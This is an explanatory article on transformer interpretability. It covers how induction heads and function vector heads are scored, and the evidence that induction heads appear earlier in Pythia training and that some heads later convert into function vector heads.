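# How function vector heads emerge after induction heads during transformer training

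## Induction heads, function vector heads and how each is measured

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The heads start with random weights and develop their roles during training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error.

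Researchers have identified what some attention heads in trained transformers do. Induction heads continue repeated sequences by copying. When a token reappears, they raise the probability of the token that followed it last time. Function vector (FV) heads encode which task a prompt demonstrates, such as pairing each word with its opposite. Both are relevant to in-context learning, a model's ability to get better at a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights.

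In checkpoints saved during training, induction heads appear before function vector (FV) heads, and some FV heads behaved like induction heads early on. Several researchers have taken this order to suggest that copying helps models develop task inference. The order alone can't establish that, because models tend to learn easy things before hard ones whether or not the easy things help. The order is also based on two scores that measure rather different things.

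### Where a head reads and what it writes

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. Every layer adds to these vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that a single head's contribution depends on two separable operations.

One operation sets the attention pattern. At the current position *i* the head has a weight $A_{ij}$ for every position *j* up to and including *i*, and these weights sum to 1. They come from comparing a "query" vector, which the head computes at the current position, with a "key" vector at each candidate position. The better the match, the larger the weight. The other operation fixes the content. The head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position by two learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and writes the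 weighted sum into the current position:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The pattern *A* determines where the head reads from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit (for query and key) and the OV circuit (for output and value). One can freeze the pattern and study what the head writes separately. The two circuits also have separate weights, so training can change one while the other stays roughly the same. This possibility is important for heads that seem to change function.

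Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the model adds their outputs together. An experimenter can therefore replace one head's output with another vector and let the rest of the model run as usual.

### The induction circuit on one short sentence

Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use as an illustration. A model with a working induction circuit will favour "sat" as the next word. The circuit needs at least two heads in two different layers, and it runs like this:

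1. **Previous-token head.** In an earlier layer, one head attends from each position to the position just before it. At "sat" it reads "cat" and writes a record of that into the vector at "sat". This vector now holds both the word itself and the word that preceded it.
2. **Match.** In a later layer, the induction head is at work on the second "cat". Its query matches positions that carry the record "preceded by cat". The position that fits is "sat", so most of the attention goes there.
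3. **Copy.** The content part of the induction head reads the word "sat" at that position and writes a vector that raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

Once "sat" is in place, the same steps yield "on", and so forth through the sentence. Because the keys contain information about the preceding token, a search for "cat" matches the token after "cat". A one-layer model has no earlier layer to put that information in the keys, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models copied more crudely, by promoting words from earlier in the text wherever those words could plausibly come next. An induction head that finds no earlier match attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

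The induction circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it should work on any tokens, including a repeated random sequence. Elhage and colleagues confirmed that it does, and Olsson and colleagues then used this test to define induction heads. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's score (copying).

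Olsson and colleagues proposed that in larger models, the heads that copy literally might also copy by analogy. Such a head would find a token *similar* to the current one and promote something *similar* to what followed it. Word-by-word translation could work this way. They gave examples of heads that behaved like this but said they could not yet prove the mechanism in general. The idea that copying might develop into something more abstract dates back at least to this proposal.

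### The induction score

To find induction heads in a model with hundreds of heads, researchers run the random-jumble test on all of them and record the attention weights. Take *s* random tokens and repeat them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the score of a head as

$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

The *i*-th token of the second copy is at position *s + i*. The same token is at position *i* in the first copy, and the token after it, at *i + 1*, is the induction target. Each term in the sum is therefore the share of attention that the head gives to the induction target, and the score is the average share.

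Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with FV heads in 12 models and provided much of the evidence on the order in which they emerge during training. To measure induction, they took 50 random tokens, repeated them once, and calculated how much attention each head placed from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, averaged over 1,000 such sequences. A head that always put all its attention on that target would score 1, while one that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.014.

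Some papers call the induction score the prefix-matching score, which is arguably a better name because the formula uses only attention weights. It measures prefix matching but not copying, so a head could score close to 1 while writing something unrelated to the token it attends to. When a paper reports that a head's induction score fell, it means that the head's attention moved away from the target on random tokens.

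### Function vectors and task vectors

Copying from the prompt cannot solve every task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call tasks like this, where the model must supply the answer itself, abstractive. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt and the model has to pick it out, as in "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the right answer is "pen". The distinction is not always clear-cut. Sentiment classification counts as abstractive, but it has only two labels, "positive" and "negative", so the correct one usually appears among the worked examples, and a model can gain from copying labels.

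In October 2023 two groups, working separately, found that a model facing an abstractive task often condenses the worked examples into a single vector.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began with a simple test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it many prompts made of antonym pairs and averaged its internal state at the last token of each prompt. They then added this average to the model's state on a single word given without examples. When they did this at layer 12, GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. A more selective version worked better. They picked the ten heads in the model with the largest causal effect, summed those heads' average outputs on a task, and called the sum the task's function vector.

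Across six tasks, GPT-J correctly answered 5.5 per cent of queries given without examples, and 57.5 per cent when the function vector was added, counting only queries that it could answer when given ten proper examples. Function vectors also worked in ordinary prose. After the words *The word "x", means*, the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms in GPT-J's continuations from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent.

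Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector is more than a fixed offset between words in the space of word meanings. If adding a vector *v* to "big" gave "small", then adding *v* to "small" should give "big" again, since the relation runs both ways. That would make 2*v* equal to zero, so *v* would be zero and have no effect. They also found that the function vector has almost no effect in late layers. It seems to trigger a computation that later layers carry out, and too few layers remain at that point to do so.

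Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, drew on learning theory to propose that the model first compresses the examples into a vector that represents the rule, then applies the rule to the query without going back to the examples. Their example is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", with the answer "Yellow". To test the proposal while keeping the query out of the vector, they ran the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the state at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the state at the arrow with the saved one.

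Across 18 tasks and several open models, inserting the vector kept around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reach with examples in the prompt. Without it, the models reached 10 to 20 per cent. In another test, the prompt demonstrated one task while the experimenters inserted the vector for a different one. When the examples changed present tense to past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

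Task vectors and function vectors are closely related, and papers don't always distinguish them. A task vector is the whole internal state at one position in one layer. A function vector is a sum of the outputs of a few chosen heads, so building one requires first identifying which heads contribute to the task.

### The FV score

Todd and colleagues rank heads for this purpose by their average indirect effect, which Yin and Steinhardt call the FV score. Computing this score for a head *a* and a task *t* takes three steps.

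1. **Task-average output.** Run the model on many correct prompts for the task and average what the head writes at the final position. Call the result $\bar a^{\,t}$.
2. **Shuffled labels.** Build prompts in which the answers no longer belong to their questions, so that the examples demonstrate nothing, and record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y* for the query.
3. **Replacement.** Run the same shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ again, but swap the head's output for $\bar a^{\,t}$, and see how far the probability of *y* rises.

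In symbols:

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. The task is antonyms, and a correct prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:". With shuffled labels, it reads "hot: late, tall: cold, early: short, big:", and the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10. The experimenter then replaces one head's output on the shuffled prompt with that head's average output over correct antonym prompts, and the probability of "small" rises to 0.25. The head's score on this prompt is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

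The published score for a head is an average over prompts and tasks. Yin and Steinhardt use 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, and every prompt has ten worked examples. These averages are far lower than 0.15. The best head in GPT-J scores about 0.053 and the best in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 0.037, while most heads score close to zero. No natural cutoff separates FV heads from other heads, so Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2 per cent by score, and they select induction heads the same way. This gives about twenty of each type in a model with 1,024 heads, and one of each in their smallest model, which has 48 heads.

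### Two scores for two different things

The induction score measures where a head attends on random tokens, while the FV score measures how a head's output affects the answer on real tasks. A head can score high on both, but the two scores' values are not directly comparable.

FV heads and induction heads can look alike on the same prompt. Todd and colleagues found that the ten strongest FV heads in GPT-J attend mostly to the answers in the worked examples, much as induction heads would. On repeated random tokens, only three of the ten still behaved like induction heads, with induction scores of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31. Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap between the top 2 per cent of heads by each score in seven of their 12 models, and 5 to 15 per cent overlap in the others. The two kinds are therefore mostly different heads, although in most models the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th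 percentile for induction score, far above a typical head.

The FV score measures a change in the model's final answer, so it depends on everything downstream of the head. If later layers cannot yet use a task signal, or if the model has not yet learned what the task requires, such as that the opposite of "big" is "small", the score will be close to zero whatever the head writes. The induction score does not depend on later layers, and this difference could explain part of the delay between the two kinds of head.

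A head can have a high FV score without holding a general representation of the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads with the largest causal effect to the heads whose representation of a concept stays the same across prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The top 20 heads of each kind barely overlap, although both kinds are in similar layers.

Ordinary induction heads continue a pattern of literal tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract roles instead. Despite the name, they are a separate set from ordinary induction heads, and their outputs behave like function vectors.

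### Heads that push against the right answer

A ranking by FV score picks out heads that help the model do a task, but *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some task-sensitive heads hinder it. The study used three models from Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. Each prompt gave four labelled number pairs, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", and the model had to work out the hidden rule (here, A if the sum exceeds 7) and label a fifth pair. Wang picked heads whose contribution depended on the labels in the examples, changed the rule behind the prompt, and checked which way each head pushed the answer.

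Across three models and two families of rules, this gave 54 cases of a head that supports the correct label, which Wang calls a writer, and 27 of a head that suppresses it, a canceller. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the 410-million-parameter model on one family of rules, removing the writers changed the correct label's margin over the wrong one by −0.25 nats (units of log-probability) and removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29. Removing both left it unchanged, so testing only the whole group would have missed both effects.

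Whether a head helps or hurts the correct answer also depends on the task. One group of heads acted as cancellers on number rules and worked against the correct answer on naming a country's capital, but supported the correct answer on antonyms. An FV score averaged over many tasks would hide these effects, because gains on some tasks would offset losses on others.

The result is weakened by the models' poor accuracy before any intervention. They got only 54.6 to 60.8 per cent right on a two-way choice, so they could barely do the task. Wang also did not choose the heads by the standard FV score, so it is unclear how much the writers and cancellers overlap with FV heads as usually defined.

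### Two meanings of in-context learning

"In-context learning" has two common measures, and this ambiguity has probably caused more confusion than any other in this area.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers on new queries after a few worked examples in the prompt. This is what most people have in mind. The other measure, which Olsson and colleagues used, ignores tasks and asks how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on. Let $L_t$ be the model's loss at the *t*-th token, that is, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Then

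$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

averaged over many texts. If the loss were 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th (again invented numbers), the difference would be 0.4. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the other way round, so that in their paper a more negative number is better. They chose this measure on purpose, because it does not depend on anyone's selection of tasks, and they acknowledged that it fails to isolate particular behaviours.

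Ordinary text, however, often repeats names, phrases and lines of code. Of the 41.7 billion tokens on which Şahin and colleagues trained their models, 31.7 per cent completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A model that learns to copy will do much better at the 500th token than at the 50th because it has more to copy from, even if it cannot infer a task.

Yin and Steinhardt showed the difference between the two kinds of head using ablation, which means replacing a head's output with an average or with zero to see how the model's performance changes. When ablating one kind of head, they excluded heads that also qualified as the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads hurt it badly. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds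 mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. On token-loss difference, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Whether induction heads drive in-context learning can therefore depend on the measure and the size of the model.

### Four claims about copying and task inference

People who say that induction heads "lead to" FV heads may mean any of four things, here in order of how much they assert:

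1. Induction comes first: induction heads form earlier in training than FV heads.
2. The same heads convert: individual heads have a high induction score early in training and a high FV score later.
3. Copying speeds up task inference: a model that learns to copy comes to infer tasks sooner, or better, than it otherwise would.
4. Copying is required: a model that never learned to copy would never learn to infer abstract tasks.

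Comparing the two scores across training checkpoints is enough to test whether induction heads appear before function vector (FV) heads. Testing whether induction heads turn into FV heads requires tracking individual heads through training, and even then the scores are not conclusive. Yin and Steinhardt favour the interpretation that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, but they also consider the possibility that a head takes on other functions without losing its original one. Its attention would then spread out and its induction score would drop, even though it still copied.

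Evidence that induction heads turn into function vector heads would not show that copying helps the model learn, either. A head might change function because its old one was no longer useful, without the model as a whole learning any faster. Copying could also help without any head changing function, if heads elsewhere in the model used the induction heads' output.

Observing a normal training run can't settle whether copying speeds things up, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Testing it requires training a model in which copying emerges later, or is weaker or stronger, and comparing it with the normal run.

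The claim that copying is required is the easiest of the four to refute, because one model that infers abstract tasks without having learned to copy would disprove it. Şahin and colleagues discuss a version of this claim, in which the sudden formation of induction heads is a "developmental prerequisite" for abstractive tasks. In practice, it is difficult to produce a model that does no copying at all, and even a weak ability to copy may be enough to support learning abstract tasks.

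## Induction heads appear first in Pythia models, function vector heads later

Most of the evidence that induction heads form before function vector (FV) heads comes from two papers. In 2022, before anyone had described FV heads, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form early in training and quite suddenly. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt measured both kinds of head at the same checkpoints and found that FV heads become measurable much later.

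### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and scored their attention heads at each saved snapshot. In models of all sizes with more than one layer, induction heads formed in one narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the large models, that is about 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

The models also got much better at using context in this window. Their token-loss difference rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and stayed there until the end of training, in small and large models alike. This is odd, since one would expect a gradual improvement that is larger in larger models. Before the window, predictions largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards they kept improving well past that point. The one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, never gained much from context.

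The training loss has a bump in the same window. A loss curve normally flattens out steadily, but here it became steeper for a while, which Olsson and colleagues saw at no other point in training. They called this the phase change. The loss averages over a huge number of tokens, so a gain in one skill like arithmetic would hardly show up in it, and the change must have affected a large share of the models' predictions.

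They compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The model became much better at finishing the name "Dursley", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This new mistake is good evidence of copying, because learning more English alone wouldn't explain it.

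Olsson and colleagues listed several reasons to be cautious about inferring cause from timing. They had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence there. The phase change might also be when a model first learns to make its layers work together, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. And a constant token-loss difference doesn't mean that the same mechanism keeps producing it. Predictions at the 50th token continue to improve during training, and improving on them by another 0.4 nats probably gets harder. New kinds of head could therefore start to produce part of that gain without changing its size.

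They also ran an experiment that changed when induction heads could form. Instead of leaving the model to learn a previous-token head, they let each head blend the key at position *j* with the one before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in token-loss difference that they otherwise lack, and deeper models showed it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that changing when a head forms can show whether its formation caused the ability to develop, whereas removing the head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point.

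However, the ability here is what token-loss difference measures, and models can score well on that measure by copying. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that induction heads cause the jump in small models, but it provides little evidence about whether they help a model infer tasks.

### Why copying comes so early

An induction circuit has several parts that are of little use separately, so its early and sudden appearance is somewhat surprising. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the parts come together. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences, each with two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The model had to give the matching label. Because the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, the model had to read them from the context rather than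 memorise them.

At first the model learned only to choose between the two labels in front of it, and was right half the time. Its loss stayed on this plateau for a while and then fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the circuit "clamped", meaning that they supplied the correct output of those parts from the start and left the model to learn the rest:

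- With a perfect previous-token attention pattern supplied, the abrupt drop remained much as before.
- With the whole first layer's contribution supplied, the drop took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000.
- With everything supplied except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly and there was no plateau.
- With only the copying supplied, there was a short plateau and a quick drop.
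- With both the copying and the first layer supplied, leaving only the match between query and key, the loss fell almost smoothly.

They concluded that the previous-token step, the match and the copy interact. Each is easy to learn when the other two are in place. The plateau arises because each is nearly useless without the others.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Suppose that the three parts have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and that the circuit works only as well as their product, so the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The push that training gives to *a* is then

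$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three strengths start at 0.1, this push is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already at 1, the push is 0.9, about ninety times stronger. So the three parts grow slowly at first, and then each one's growth speeds up the others.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a similar task, with *N* pairs of items and labels followed by a query item. They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, 19 independent numbers describe every change training makes to the weights, however large the model is. In their experiments, only three of these numbers grew large. They set how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the query attends to the label of the matching item, and how strongly the model outputs what it has retrieved. When the researchers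 trained only these three, the induction head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster.

They also proved that the three numbers grow in a fixed order. The output strength grows first, after a time proportional to *N*. Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes a little of the right label, so outputting it helps from the start. This probably explains the plateau in the image task, where the model chose evenly between the two labels. The match grows next, after a time proportional to $N^2$, because the untrained first layer passes on only a weak signal from each item. Once the match works, training strongly favors improving the first layer, and its attention to the preceding item grows soon after. Learning therefore takes about a hundred times as long when the context has ten times as many pairs.

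The proofs need strong assumptions: all weights start at zero, each training step averages over all possible data, and, for the result on timing, only those three numbers can change and the inputs don't overlap. In real language models, the part that comes last in the theory seems to come first. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracks two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, through 22 public checkpoints each. In both, the previous-token score jumps from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction follows within the same window. This is probably because knowing the previous token is useful by itself in ordinary text, where the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone. In the artificial task, it is useful only as part of the circuit.

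Ordinary text also strongly rewards copying. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) generated training text in which they controlled frequency, which is how often a token reappears and gives the model a chance to copy what followed it before, and reliability, which is how often copying would be correct. They trained 60 small models on different combinations of the two. When copying was correct only 10 per cent of the time, induction heads never formed, even when 90 per cent of tokens offered a chance to copy. They did form when only 10 per cent of tokens offered a chance but copying was correct 90 per cent of the time, although the number of repeated pairs was the same.

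Induction heads formed even with a frequency of 10 per cent and a reliability of 30 per cent, when only about 3 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair. The share was about ten times as high in the ordinary text that Şahin and colleagues used for training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Aoyama and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens in this experiment, but the share in ordinary text appears to be well above the level at which induction heads form.

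Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for the timing. If *B* is the batch size (the number of sequences in each training step) and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads start to form at step

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

They fitted this to 35 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, including six from Pythia. The correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens was 0.986, and model size made no detectable difference. Doubling the batch size makes induction heads start forming about 23 per cent earlier in steps but about 55 per cent later in tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore specific to how Olsson and colleagues trained their models. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models on only 1 billion tokens each, and most still formed induction heads.

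More repetition in the text made induction scores rise faster, but they did not start rising significantly earlier. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) suggests that extra training on copying helps only once a model has reached a certain stage. Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters several times, with the same starting parameter values and the same data in the same order. In each run, they gave four times the normal weight to tokens that completed a repeated pattern during one 500-step period. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000. Extra weight within the first 1,500 steps delayed induction heads or stopped stable ones from forming.

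One would expect FV heads to appear later than induction heads even if copying did nothing to help them form. An induction circuit has three parts, works on any tokens and improves predictions throughout ordinary text. Recognising that a prompt asks for opposites is useful much less often, and it also requires the model to know the opposites.

### The timeline in Pythia

To compare the two kinds of head, researchers need a model with public checkpoints from the start of training, and few models have them. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. Induction heads would normally have formed long before either model's first one. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, describes 154 checkpoints for each model, saved at step 0, at powers of two from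 step 1 to step 512, and then at every 1,000th step. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt used eight of these checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they averaged the induction scores of the top 2 per cent of heads by that score, and did the same for FV scores. They also measured few-shot accuracy. All seven models showed the same pattern:

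| Training step | Tokens seen | Share of training | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% | Induction scores rise sharply and few-shot accuracy starts to improve |
| About 16,000 | 34 billion | 11% | FV scores start to rise |
| 143,000 (end) | 300 billion | 100% | Induction scores have levelled off or fallen slightly, while FV scores and few-shot accuracy have risen throughout |

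Induction scores rise sharply and then stay roughly level, while FV scores climb gradually for the remaining nine-tenths of training. Yin and Steinhardt take this to mean that induction is a simple mechanism that models can learn early, and that the FV mechanism is more complex and needs longer training. The curves fit that interpretation, but the gradual rise might also come from how the FV score is calculated. The score averages over 37 tasks, so if a head became useful for different tasks at different times, the average would rise gradually even if each task's score jumped.

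It is not surprising that these heads emerge at similar points in training across models of such different sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) covers Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and finds that several other kinds of head also emerge after similar numbers of tokens regardless of model size. These include successor heads, which help a model continue ordered series such as the days of the week. The seven Pythia models also share their training settings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven models trained with different settings would be.

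By the end of training, induction heads and FV heads are mostly separate, in the Pythia models and in the five others that Yin and Steinhardt studied (four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model). Most induction heads are in the early-middle layers, and FV heads are slightly deeper. Even so, induction heads score well above average on the test for FV heads, and FV heads score well above average on the test for induction heads.

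Because of this correlation, removing more of the top induction heads also removes more FV heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without regard to their FV scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. Earlier researchers had seen similar drops and concluded that induction heads drive few-shot learning. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top FV heads, removing induction heads from the larger models lowered accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing only FV heads still lowered accuracy, and the difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size.

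They chose the FV heads using 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so the heads were not selected for their importance to the test tasks. Some of the 19 were variations on existing tasks, though, which makes the separation less strict.

In large, fully trained models, few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads, which emerge later than induction heads. This finding covers only the end of training, so induction heads may have been important earlier.

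### How far to trust the timeline

The order looks secure, but the exact dates are much less certain, mainly because eight checkpoints are very few for a run of 143,000 steps. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced on a log scale from step 1,000 to the end, each would come at about twice the step number of the last. A rise first visible at step 16,000 could then have started at any time after step 8,000. FV heads would still appear well after induction heads, but the delay could be half as long as it seems.

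The start of induction is also hard to date, because there are no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. For Pythia's batch size and sequence length, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives a start at around step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, though this is not an independent prediction because they used Pythia models to fit the formula. Induction scores would then begin to rise before step 512 and be high by step 1,000.

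Lee and colleagues ran into the same problem when they measured how strongly learning to predict some tokens affects a model's predictions of others, particularly tokens that complete a repeated pattern. In the public checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, a link between these tokens began to appear as early as step 128, strengthened for roughly 30,000 steps, and then declined. They judged the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 too far apart to show the details, so they trained a model of the same size from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. In the new run, the scores of the heads that would become induction heads began to rise just before this link strengthened sharply.

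*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks induction and function vector scores in newer models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the regular checkpoints are too far apart to show when induction heads first appear.

A more important complication is that few-shot accuracy starts to rise at around step 1,000, at the same time as induction scores. Between then and step 16,000, the models trained on more than 30 billion tokens and got steadily better at few-shot tasks, while their FV scores barely changed. If FV heads make few-shot learning work, something else must have caused this early improvement.

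Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads account for the early gains and FV heads for the later ones. This is plausible for tasks such as sentiment classification, where copying labels from the prompt helps. But almost everything about a model improves quickly around step 1,000, so other changes could also explain the early gains. For example, the model might learn to answer with the right type of word, such as a city when the examples give cities, and so guess the right one more often. FV heads might also have already been contributing, but too weakly to show up in the average.

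Ablating heads partway through training, say at step 8,000, could help decide between these possibilities. Yin and Steinhardt ran their ablations on finished models. If removing induction heads at step 8,000 eliminated most of the model's few-shot accuracy, but removing them at the end of training did not, that would be good evidence that the model shifts from relying on induction heads to relying on FV heads. The emergence of FV heads would then mark a change in how models do few-shot tasks, rather than the point at which they first become able to do them.

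Arguably, the FV score is also bound to rise late because it depends on how well the whole model can do the task. Suppose an early checkpoint gives "small" a probability of only 0.03 as the opposite of "big" after ten proper examples, and 0.02 after shuffled ones (these numbers are invented). A single head's output is unlikely to raise this probability much more than the proper examples do, so the head's score would be around 0.01 at best. Even if the head already represented "give the opposite" well, its score would stay low until the rest of the model had learned more opposites, and would then rise without any change in the head.

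The induction score has no such limit, so part of the delay between the two scores could be the time a model needs to learn vocabulary and facts.

This probably doesn't explain the whole delay. The rise in few-shot accuracy from step 1,000 suggests that the models could do some of the tasks, at least in part, long before step 16,000, so FV scores could have risen somewhat earlier. How much they could have risen depends on why accuracy was rising. If the models were mostly copying labels, they may still have learned very little about opposites or capital cities.

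Dividing each FV score by the improvement that proper examples produce over shuffled ones at the same checkpoint could correct for this. At step 8,000, the corrected score should still be low if FV heads form late, but already high if they form early and have little effect until the model learns the tasks' answers. If FV scores depend on what the model knows, they should also rise at different times for different tasks, earliest for those whose answers the model learns first. An average over 37 tasks would hide these differences.

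## Heads that start as induction heads and end as function vector heads

Average scores show that induction comes first, but they don't track individual heads. The heads in the top 2 per cent can change from one checkpoint to the next, so the averages don't rule out that induction heads and function vector (FV) heads formed separately. Yin and Steinhardt also plotted the scores of single heads and found that many FV heads had looked like induction heads early in training. A head that shifts from a high induction score to a high FV score has undergone head conversion.

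### Single heads through training

In each of the seven Pythia models, they took the top 2 per cent of heads by final induction score and the top 2 per cent by final FV score. This gave about 63 FV heads, roughly two-thirds of them in the two largest models. They then plotted both scores for each selected head at the same eight checkpoints.

Many of the FV heads had high induction scores early in training. These scores rose at around the same time as those of the heads that ended as induction heads, and reached similar levels. They then fell gradually while the heads' FV scores rose. Other FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, so a head doesn't have to start as an induction head to become an FV head. The heads that ended as induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

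Yin and Steinhardt use "induction head" in two senses when describing these results, which makes two of their statements seem contradictory. In the introduction, they write that "many induction heads evolve into FV heads during training", where an induction head is one with a high induction score early in training. In the analysis, they report "no instances of induction heads that develop significant FV capabilities", where an induction head is one that is still among the top induction heads at the end of training. The statements are compatible because a head that converts has usually dropped out of the top group by then.

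Even then, "no instances" is probably a little too strong. In five of the 12 models studied, 5 to 15 per cent of the final induction heads were also final FV heads. Four of the 12 have so few heads that a single shared head would be a third or more of the final induction heads, so the five must be among the other eight. Only four of those eight are from outside the Pythia family, so at least one Pythia model must have finished training with a head that scored high on both measures.

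They also stress that conversion goes only one way, since they never saw an FV head turn into an induction head. This is weak evidence about how the two mechanisms are related, because FV scores barely rise before about step 16,000, and average induction scores have stopped rising by then. Conversions in the other direction would probably be rare even if nothing prevented them.

### How many heads convert?

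Yin and Steinhardt released the paper as a preprint in February 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, that July. In both abstracts, they write that "many" FV heads start as induction heads, though a table in the preprint has "some". They end the preprint's abstract by speculating that induction helps models learn the FV mechanism "that ultimately drives ICL" (in-context learning). They dropped those words from the published abstract but still describe FV heads there as the main driver of few-shot learning. In a summary for a general audience, they suggest that induction heads "may be a stepping stone" to FV heads.

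Neither the preprint's main text nor the published abstract gives the share of FV heads that converted, though machine-written summaries of the paper sometimes put it at about 60 per cent. The share would depend on how high a head's early induction score must be for it to count as an induction head, and the preprint sets no cutoff. With only about 63 heads, most of them in two models, a small change in the cutoff could shift the share considerably.

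### Did the heads switch, or take on a second function?

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about these heads. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A head would learn to copy first because copying is simple, and would stop copying once the FV mechanism proved more useful for few-shot tasks. The second is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A converted head would then still copy, and its induction score would fall only because its attention spreads out.

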